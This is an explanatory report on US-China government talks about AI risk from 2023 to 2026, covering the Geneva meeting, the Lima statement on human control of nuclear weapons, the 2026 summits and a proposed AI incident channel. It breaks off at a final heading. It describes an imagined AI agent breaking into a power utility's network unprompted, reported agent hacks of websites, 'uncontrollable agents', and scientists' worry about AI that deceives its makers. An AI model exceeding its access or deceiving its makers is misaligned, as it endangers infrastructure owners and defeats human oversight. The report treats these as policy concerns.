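# US-China talks on AI risk and a channel for AI incidents

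## What are the US-China talks on AI risk?

The US-China talks on AI risk are official exchanges between the United States and China about the dangers of artificial intelligence: accidents, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and use in war. The talks began in November 2023, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should meet to discuss AI risk. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. President Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026, and at their Washington summit that September they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and a channel through which either government can contact the other about an AI incident.

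China and the United States agreed to exchange views and open a line of communication. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the official list of results from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains no limits on the AI that either country may build.

The Chinese ministry calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides would use Trump's term. American officials use "SI" to mean AI. The United Nations has a separate AI Dialogue, open to every government.

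### Talking, warning and limiting

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the control network of a Chinese power utility without being told to. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, often with access to the internet and other tools. This case is imaginary, but OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

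An American official who wanted to explain the break-in that same night would need an incident channel, a standing line, open between meetings, that either government can use to warn or question the other about a serious AI event. A dialogue is a scheduled meeting of officials, where the two sides might discuss some weeks later how the agent got loose and which tests could have caught it. An arms-control agreement would have applied before that Sunday, by forbidding both countries to run such agents or by limiting what the agents could do. Such agreements usually give each side some means to check on the other. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check that they had.

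Few people expect anything like the missile treaty for AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, considers an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. He also thinks Trump feels free to allow the talks because Trump is confident the United States is ahead. That confidence would presumably make a treaty harder to agree on, since a cap would most restrict the country that would reach it first.

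The Sunday-night call would be deconfliction, which means exchanging information so that one side's actions or accidents do not look to the other like an attack. Two governments can do this without agreeing on anything else, even if each believes the other is reckless. "Confidence-building measure" is a broader term for any step that makes intentions easier to read without limiting weapons or technology, such as a notification, a visit or a hotline. The Chinese list of September's results includes one such measure outside the AI talks themselves, a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

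Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. The 2024 Geneva meeting was Track 1, which means it was between governments. Track 2 talks involve scholars, former officials and companies, who can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. At a Track 2 meeting of scientists in Shanghai in July 2025, Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and leading Chinese researchers discussed the danger of AI systems that deceive their makers, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

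Most of the worry on both tracks concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the spring of 2026. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so it is awkward to base a rule on the term.

### Why neither country can deal with the risks alone

No country can, by itself, address the risks that Washington and Beijing have put on their agenda, though the reason differs for each risk. Other measures don't need another country's agreement. A government can protect its own power stations, for example, and make its own companies test their models. The United Nations therefore makes too broad a claim when it says, on the web page for its own dialogue, that no country can address the risks of AI alone.

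**An accident can look like an attack.** In the imaginary case above, the American company might know within hours that its agent had gone astray, but engineers at the Chinese utility would see only an intrusion from an American address. Attribution, or finding out who or what caused an intrusion and whether it was deliberate, is slow, and better defences do not supply the missing evidence, which is in the other country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes the same point about the OpenAI hacks. He says that if something similar affected sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He calls a hotline "a step in the right direction". But a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so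 a phone call settles little unless the caller can add something the other side can check, such as a record of what the agent did or the means to shut it off.

**Dangerous capabilities in the hands of criminals or terrorists.** US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the American side of the talks, has said they could cover protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi used similar language about the September summit, saying the two leaders agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

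Each government can police only its own companies. If American developers train their models to refuse to help with a pathogen, a terrorist can try a Chinese model instead, and vice versa. Open-weight models make this problem worse because once a developer has published a model's trained parameters, anyone can run and alter it, and no government can withdraw it.

Bessent has also offered what amounts to a rival answer. In November he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The argument has some merit for hacking, since a defender with the better model may find a vulnerability first. But a lead does not stop attackers from using a model that has already been published,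 and it is hard to see how it would stop somebody with a pathogen.

**Military use.** When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made that statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). After the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, Bessent claimed that Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed to launch "no major military operation" without a human being involved. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a looser version of Xi's words, that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's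 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

A country can keep its own officers in charge of its weapons, but it cannot on its own make the other side do the same, and it would suffer the consequences if the other side's machine made a mistake. Commanders who believe that a rival has handed decisions to faster machines will also feel pressure to do so themselves, even if they think it unwise, so restraint is hard for one side to keep up without some belief that the other is showing it too. A commitment to human control comes closest to arms control of anything on the agenda, because it is a promise about conduct. Neither Biden's staff in the Lima readout nor Bessent in his remarks on CNBC described a way to check that the promise is kept.

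### The meetings so far

The two governments have described these meetings differently from the start. After the first one, in Woodside, California, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement in two sentences and did not say what the talks would be for. The American side wrote about addressing the risks of advanced AI systems and improving AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, judged the Chinese statement vaguer and noted that both the form and the substance of the talks were unclear.

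Meetings between Trump and Xi became more frequent in 2026. They met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, and *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, described that summit as probably the first of four that year. Three had taken place by 4 December 2026. The fourth is due at the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026) and *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) both give the G20 dates as 14 and 15 December.

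| Date | Place | Step on AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside | Biden and Xi agree to start government talks on AI | Published accounts on both sides |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold the talks | The White House later called the dialogue "candid and constructive" |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Published US readout |
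| 14–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi adopt "strategic stability" as their aim; China later places the AI dialogue under it | Published accounts on both sides |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Published texts on both sides |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans in major military decisions, according to Bessent, and to set "joint guardrails", according to Trump | Spoken remarks; the Chinese readout promises more cooperation on AI |
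| 14–15 December 2026 | Doral, near Miami | Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit | Still to come on 4 December |

### Why it takes a leaders' meeting

Officials could in principle settle most of this without their presidents, but the agreements cluster around summits, probably because a summit gives officials a deadline. Without one, they might have gone on disagreeing about a hotline for a year. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts discussed AI during their trade consultations on the weekend before Xi arrived for the Washington meeting. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. The White House had published the result by the following Friday night.

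A summit also forces each government to settle its internal disagreements. The American cabinet is split on China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling it American chips, while Bessent takes a more hawkish line, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Agencies that disagree can leave a draft unfinished indefinitely, but before a summit they have to agree on one text to give the president.

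The negotiators' authority is also limited. A treasury secretary cannot commit the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and a Chinese foreign ministry official cannot commit the army, which answers to a commission that Xi chairs. The September list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows how leaders can supply the missing authority. In the item on trade, the two presidents "endorse the outcomes" that their negotiating teams had reached and give instructions to carry them out. Similarly, the Geneva talks took place six months after Biden and Xi had told their governments to hold them.

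Negotiators working to a deadline will produce a text, though, and vague texts are the quickest to agree on. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and concluded that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Trump's "joint guardrails", which he announced at a press briefing on 20 November, are a clearer example of vagueness. WGCU found no further details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

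Some analysts think the delay suits Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, said that Xi's goal in the three summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported. He was speaking of the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan. His criticism applies less to AI risk, because more talks are a large part of what both governments say they want on that issue. It would be stronger if the two governments kept meeting without setting up the channel.

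Authority that comes from two leaders also ends when they leave office. Biden left office two months after Lima, and official talks on AI resumed only in 2026, under his successor. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted alongside this remark that Trump has two years left in the White House. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the September agreements as an attempt to get around this limit. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), he said their emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy can.

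## What did the talks of 2023 and 2024 achieve?

The first round of US-China talks on AI led to one official meeting, in Geneva, and one sentence about nuclear weapons that the two governments agreed on in Lima. The meeting went badly, and they never held another. The sentence is not legally binding, but Beijing had reportedly resisted it for months, and it was the most concrete agreement on AI that the two governments reached before 2026.

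### From Woodside to Geneva

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for AI talks and then put it to their presidents. When Biden and Xi endorsed it at Woodside in November 2023, the governments' published summaries of the meeting mentioned it only briefly. The White House tied the talks to safety, while Chinese state media, as in *Xi, Biden conclude 'strategic, historic and directional' summit*, listed them among several areas of cooperation, next to a working group on counter-narcotics. The Americans treated AI as a problem to work on, but the Chinese seem to have seen the talks as one more sign that relations were improving.

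It took six months to turn this into a meeting. Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi made some progress in Bangkok, and Sullivan then thought a dialogue could start within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang then agreed on the talks in Beijing in April 2024, Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

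The two governments announced different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) listed only how each government understood and tried to address the risks of advanced AI. China's foreign ministry added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). That phrase could cover almost anything, including American restrictions on chip sales to China.

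US officials had already refused to negotiate over those restrictions, which were probably China's largest grievance. On the Friday before the Geneva meeting, they told reporters that the talks would not aim at any particular result, that joint research was out of the question and that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). By then the US had revised its export rules several times in 18 months to keep advanced Nvidia chips out of China. The agenda still included an item under which China could raise the restrictions.

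### One day in Geneva

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the Chinese readout as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces.

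Most of what has come out about the discussion itself comes from Americans. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a newspaper report from May 2026, relies on four unnamed people who attended. They recalled a large US delegation that arrived with high hopes and lost them quickly. The Americans wanted to talk about AI that escapes human control. The Chinese treated this as an academic worry, almost a theoretical one, and soon turned to export controls. (The high hopes sit oddly with the Friday briefing, but perhaps the Americans had expected nothing on paper and still hoped for a real discussion.)

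Sullivan gave the newspaper two explanations for the Chinese reaction. He said Chinese officials "naturally" see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also said China had a different idea of what AI was for. American companies were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, while Chinese companies were putting AI into factories and services. Talking about losing control of a future system therefore seemed "a bit abstract" to the Chinese.

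Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was ever so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its dangers. He notes that Chinese technologists watch the American laboratories closely and that the heads of China's own laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power. To him, this suggests that China has fallen behind rather than chosen not to compete. That's a reasonable inference about 2026, but his examples are mostly recent, including the Chinese reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, and are weak evidence of what Yang's delegation believed two years earlier. The diplomats may have found the subject remote even if Chinese engineers did not.

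The Chinese account of the same day is quite different. Its English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), describes the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive". It reports that the Chinese side explained its principle of putting people first, argued for the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, and protested against American "restrictions and repression" aimed at Chinese AI.

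A second White House *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), issued the day after the meeting, called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said the Americans had spoken of AI's benefits for rich and poor countries and raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". It did not specify the misuse, but Geopolitechs guessed that it involved surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Each government published its own complaint but not the other's.

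Chinese commentators did not regard the meeting as a failure. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), in the state-run China Daily, quoted experts who welcomed a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of governing AI. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the state-run tabloid Global Times, was harsher about Washington, with experts blaming American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation that China was open to.

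The choice of Yang to lead may explain some of this. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that Beijing gave the job to the department that manages relations with the United States rather than to the officials who usually negotiate on AI. The newsletter concludes that China saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate. On that view, chips were relevant to the talks when Yang brought them up.

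### Why no second meeting followed

American commentators usually attribute the talks' problems to who attended. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say much the same in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

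The lists of participants do not fit this claim well. China's delegation included its science ministry and its internet regulator, and the two Americans in charge held policy jobs. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that technical expertise overall was "sorely lacking in Geneva". The announcements before the meeting do confirm Singer's other claim, that the two sides had expected different conversations.

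In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China centre, blames poor preparation. He calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and wants both governments to align their agendas before they meet again. This would surely have helped, but part of the mismatch was deliberate. Beijing wanted chips on the agenda, and Washington did not want to negotiate over them. Better preparation would not have removed that disagreement, though it might have revealed it before the delegations flew to Switzerland.

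For a while, a second meeting still looked likely. The newsletter Geopolitechs predicted one soon after Geneva because both governments had spoken of continuing, and it later reported that they had agreed to hold it, but they never did. In Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (roughly, "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), an article published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian wrote in September 2026 that the two countries had held no formal dialogue on AI in the two years since.

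Time was short because the delegations met less than six months before the American election. Sullivan also thinks that Xi and Wang sincerely wanted to cooperate on AI but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. In 2024, according to Singer, Washington rejected easing chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety, a trade that might have interested Beijing.

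### The sentence from Lima

The two governments instead produced a statement about nuclear weapons, which American officials had wanted for some time. Sullivan had earlier suggested that the nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. On the day of the Geneva meeting, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use and that China's military had made no such pledge (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

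China agreed only "after months of reported resistance", according to GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed since Beijing refused, that same autumn, to sign a Seoul conference document ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain. According to the White House transcript, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

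Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, and their governments published three texts about the meeting. The White House published its readout that day. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is dated the following morning. A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson added a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

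| Text | On nuclear weapons, the leaders … | On military AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| US readout | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" |
| Chinese readout | "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No sentence |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |

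The wording on nuclear weapons is identical apart from the verb, and the spokesperson's version uses the same verb too. Given how closely the texts match, officials had almost certainly agreed on the wording beforehand. The first Chinese text omitted the sentence on military AI, but the spokesperson restored it later that day, so the omission does not show that Beijing had dropped it.

None of the three sentences on nuclear weapons mentions AI, but their meaning is clear because each directly follows a passage about AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, made the reference to AI explicit by writing "human control, instead of AI" in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

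### What the sentence commits anyone to

The talks of 2023 and 2024 had no legal effect. The two presidents did not sign a joint document. Each government published its own description of what both men had affirmed, which makes their statement a parallel declaration. Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would present the point as an agreement, but the presidents had affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising an action.

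Neither government defined "human control" or "the decision to use", and it is unclear what either phrase would mean in a crisis. They also did not provide for inspections, set up a body to follow up, or give one side a way to complain about the other. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* noted at the time that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

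The statement also covers less than some later summaries suggest. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes an accord to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons. Command and control includes the warning sensors, the advice that reaches a president and the lines that carry his orders. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a country could automate a good deal of the rest without contradicting it. Sullivan had earlier suggested something broader.

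MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, not restraint itself. Each government, they write, already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other did.

### Did it cost China anything?

Much of the case that the Lima statement required little comes from people who supported it. Six months earlier, Scharre had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of the weapons to AI. The United States had already made its own pledge two years before, so the statement contained nothing new for Washington.

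Sullivan replies that no security agreement between these two governments is easy. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan 2026, as published by Arab News), he concedes that the statement may look like an easy diplomatic win. But he argues that Chinese officials tend to distrust any American plan for reducing risk, and that Russia had fought comparable wording in international forums. China therefore accepted from an American president something that Russia, its closest major partner, had been resisting. Sullivan now calls the statement "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries "could actually do something on AI".

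The order of events supports Sullivan's view, though he helped to bring the statement about and has little reason to play it down. China did not agree at Woodside, refused in Seoul and agreed in Lima, so its position changed while the dispute over chips was still going on. Xi complained about export controls at the Lima meeting but did not delay the statement over them.

China became more willing to state a principle. The sentence did not oblige either country to change any weapon or procedure, so it is weak evidence of what China would accept if a commitment on AI meant giving something up. It is fairly good evidence that China would not treat every American proposal on AI as a trap, although one could easily have concluded from Geneva that it would. The two governments had also co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations General Assembly, as both mentioned in Lima, but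 this too required little of either.

### The scholars' talks

By then, American and Chinese scholars had been discussing AI and national security for about five years. Brookings and Tsinghua run a Track 2 dialogue on the subject that was in about its seventh year when Hass spoke about it in July 2026. R. David Edelman, a technology specialist at MIT, takes part on the American side, and Xiao is his Chinese counterpart.

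Edelman, a former official, said on the podcast that governments might want unofficial talks because people in office do not have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of each question, so they rely on outsiders to work through the possibilities. Governments can also deny any connection with an idea that turns out to be embarrassing, he said. Brookings adds that scholars can take up a new issue before governments have fully developed their positions. Hass described the progress as "jagged", with meetings that seemed to go nowhere and then sudden jumps.

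It is hard to establish whether the scholars influenced the Lima sentence, partly because the deniability that Edelman values lets a government borrow an idea without saying where it came from. The American readout presents the sentence as building on the governments' own dialogue and on the United Nations resolutions, and Hass and Edelman did not claim credit for it. Some influence is plausible because the scholars' dialogue dealt with the right subject and began years earlier, but that argument rests on timing, and a participant's account or a draft would be needed to confirm it.

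The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists to discuss a subject closer to the one the Chinese delegation in Geneva reportedly brushed aside. Their Shanghai meeting on deceptive AI, which leading Chinese researchers attended, came eight months after Lima, too late to affect the statement. But it lends some support, at least for 2025, to Remler's suspicion that Chinese experts took loss of control more seriously than the diplomats had indicated. It also meant that some Americans and Chinese were still discussing the problem when their governments were not.

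### What lapsed in January 2025

About a week after the 2024 US election, a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement. "No, obviously not," he replied. In May 2024, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks.

Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it" because their attitude to AI was far more laissez-faire. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration, as did the State Department post for emerging technology that Center, one of the two American leads in Geneva, had held. Contacts over AI continued in 2025, but Geopolitechs describes them as mostly about chip exports and computing power.

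The Asia Society attributes the collapse mainly to staffing. It says the channel relied on generalist diplomats and White House officials, when it needed institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Sullivan says the new administration could have continued the talks but did not want to, which is a simpler explanation and probably a more accurate one. A better-staffed office might have survived the transition, but it would still have needed the administration's permission to meet the Chinese.

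Neither government had to do anything to maintain the statement on nuclear weapons, because it had no office or scheduled meetings. In 2026, the Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

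## What did each government say it wanted before the Beijing summit of May 2026?

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, American officials said they wanted to explore a "channel of communication" with China on AI. China's government said little in public, though it had reportedly proposed regular talks and suggested who should lead them. Neither side promised anything. The two presidents agreed at the summit that their governments would talk, but the governments did not publish texts on an AI dialogue and an incident channel until September.

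A government commits itself least by being willing to explore a subject, more by agreeing to hold talks on it, and most by agreeing on a text. Bessent's interviews made the three easy to confuse, and some news reports in May did confuse them.

### How Mythos changed Washington's mind

The Trump administration had denounced AI regulation for more than a year when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software. An intruder who finds an unknown flaw before the software's maker can repair it can use it to break in. Anthropic planned to release the model only to selected business partners at first, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Banks and governments around the world rushed to strengthen their defences, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported on 13 May.

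Bessent's main worry seems to have been the banks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that he came away "spooked" from a meeting with the heads of America's largest banks about the banks' weaknesses, and then advised colleagues that the government should review new models. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent's department worked with the 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses and planned to do the same with regional and community banks. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system.

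The rest of the White House was less sure what to do, and the administration approached China about AI risk before it had decided what to ask of its own companies. In the first week of May, Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, suggested an executive order requiring companies to prove a new model safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". That night the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026) reported both remarks, along with new agreements under which Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. The White House also sent the industry a memo that week assuring it that any federal review would be voluntary.

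Mythos was an American model that few people could use, but it mattered to talks with China partly because officials expected Chinese developers to catch up. Trump's aides were increasingly concerned about advanced models under development in China, according to *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade* (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026). In an April memo, the White House had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one to copy its abilities cheaply. It said the copying deliberately strips away the original's safeguards, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the practice. If a Chinese developer published the parameters of a model like Mythos, Anthropic's limits on who could use its own model would no longer protect American banks.

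China had a different reason to worry. Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*. Chinese institutions would benefit when Anthropic's partners fixed software used worldwide, but presumably nobody with access to Mythos was checking software written in China. IDC China, a market research firm, warned of a "generational gap" between Chinese and Western defences, Chen reported. In an essay published on 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and influential Beijing think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly the risks were growing.

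Both governments therefore had reasons to fear what criminals might do with such a model, but much less reason to limit what their own spies did with it. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that America's National Security Agency was already testing Mythos. Anthropic had accused Beijing the previous November of using another of its models, Claude, to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Bessent probably kept talking about "non-state actors" because Washington and Beijing could both oppose terrorists without giving up any hacking of their own.

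### What American officials said they wanted

The first public sign of talks came on 6 May, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and China were considering official discussions about AI and might put it on the summit agenda. Bessent was leading the American side and Beijing had not yet named a counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026), though Reuters could not immediately confirm the Journal's report.

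On Sunday 10 May, senior administration officials briefed reporters anonymously on the trip. One said it was good to have a channel of communication on AI, as on other subjects of intense interest to both countries. The channel's form and degree of formality were "yet to be determined".

Accounts of the official's next sentence differ. *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up* (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2026) quotes the official as wanting to "open up a conversation and see if we should establish a channel of communication". Hunnicutt and Bose have almost the same words, and so does Axios. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* instead quotes the official as saying, "We should establish a channel of communication on that matter," which is a recommendation rather than an open question. The tentative wording is much better supported, and it fits *Trump trip to China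 to focus on Iran, AI, and trade* (Talcott, 2026), which described any AI discussions as preliminary. On 10 May, then, the American position was still at the first level, a willingness to explore.

In these five reports, neither the reporters nor the officials they quote use the word "deconfliction". Hunnicutt and Bose come closest, writing in their own summary that the two sides needed a channel "to avoid conflicts" arising from the use of advanced models. The officials may well have had deconfliction in mind, since a channel is an obvious tool for it, but in these accounts they described only the channel, without saying what would count as an incident, who would answer a call or what the caller would have to disclose.

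The administration also kept expectations low. Two US officials who knew of the preparations told Chen that substantive commitments were unlikely, although Trump would put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi for the first time. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI. In his view, they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race and thought the country had to speed up to win. His description fits the administration's earlier position better than Bessent's in May, but he was right that many officials had not changed their minds. In September the administration was still divided over whether to negotiate.

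### What China said it wanted

China's embassy in Washington declined to comment on the officials' briefing. In an interview before the summit, Ambassador Xie Feng said he wanted the United States and China to compete in a "race to the top" on AI safety and, like careful drivers, to "check brakes" first, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The newsletter took this as a sign that China would discuss safety questions beyond the spread of models to non-state actors. That seems right, but these remarks did not commit his government to a meeting, a subject or a date.

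China's private proposal was more definite. It suggested a formal mechanism for AI dialogue under Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, according to a single anonymous source whom Chen describes as briefed on China's outreach. A week earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Beijing had yet to name a counterpart. The proposal would suggest that China was ready for regular talks while American officials were still asking in public whether to have a channel, but neither government announced such an arrangement in May. The choice of two finance officials surprised some people because neither of their ministries specialises in AI. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai thought it was practical because the trade negotiators already met often and had a stable channel.

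Some prominent Chinese figures wanted talks before Mythos became publicly known. In January, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the two governments to revive their AI dialogue. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither held office, so their remarks are only weak evidence of what the government wanted. But in the days before the summit, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, described AI safety as a challenge that China and the United States shared. Sullivan had found Xi and Wang less worried than the Americans in 2024, but in May 2026 he thought that "their level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up".

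Chinese scholars were more specific than their government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and argued for narrow projects where both countries clearly faced the same danger. These included exchanges on how to test models, exercises based on imagined AI accidents, and a way to communicate about real ones. She also warned that a malfunctioning AI system might look like a deliberate attack.

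They were also suspicious of American motives. The week before the summit, the Communist Party's main journal accused the West of a "systematic ecosystem blockade" against Chinese AI. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told Chen that China probably hoped the United States would distinguish between governing AI and containing China's technology. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explained why this was difficult. If Americans see AI as something whose spread they must stop, while the Chinese see it as a general-purpose technology that everybody needs, a measure that one side considers safety can look like an attack to the other.

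### What the summit produced

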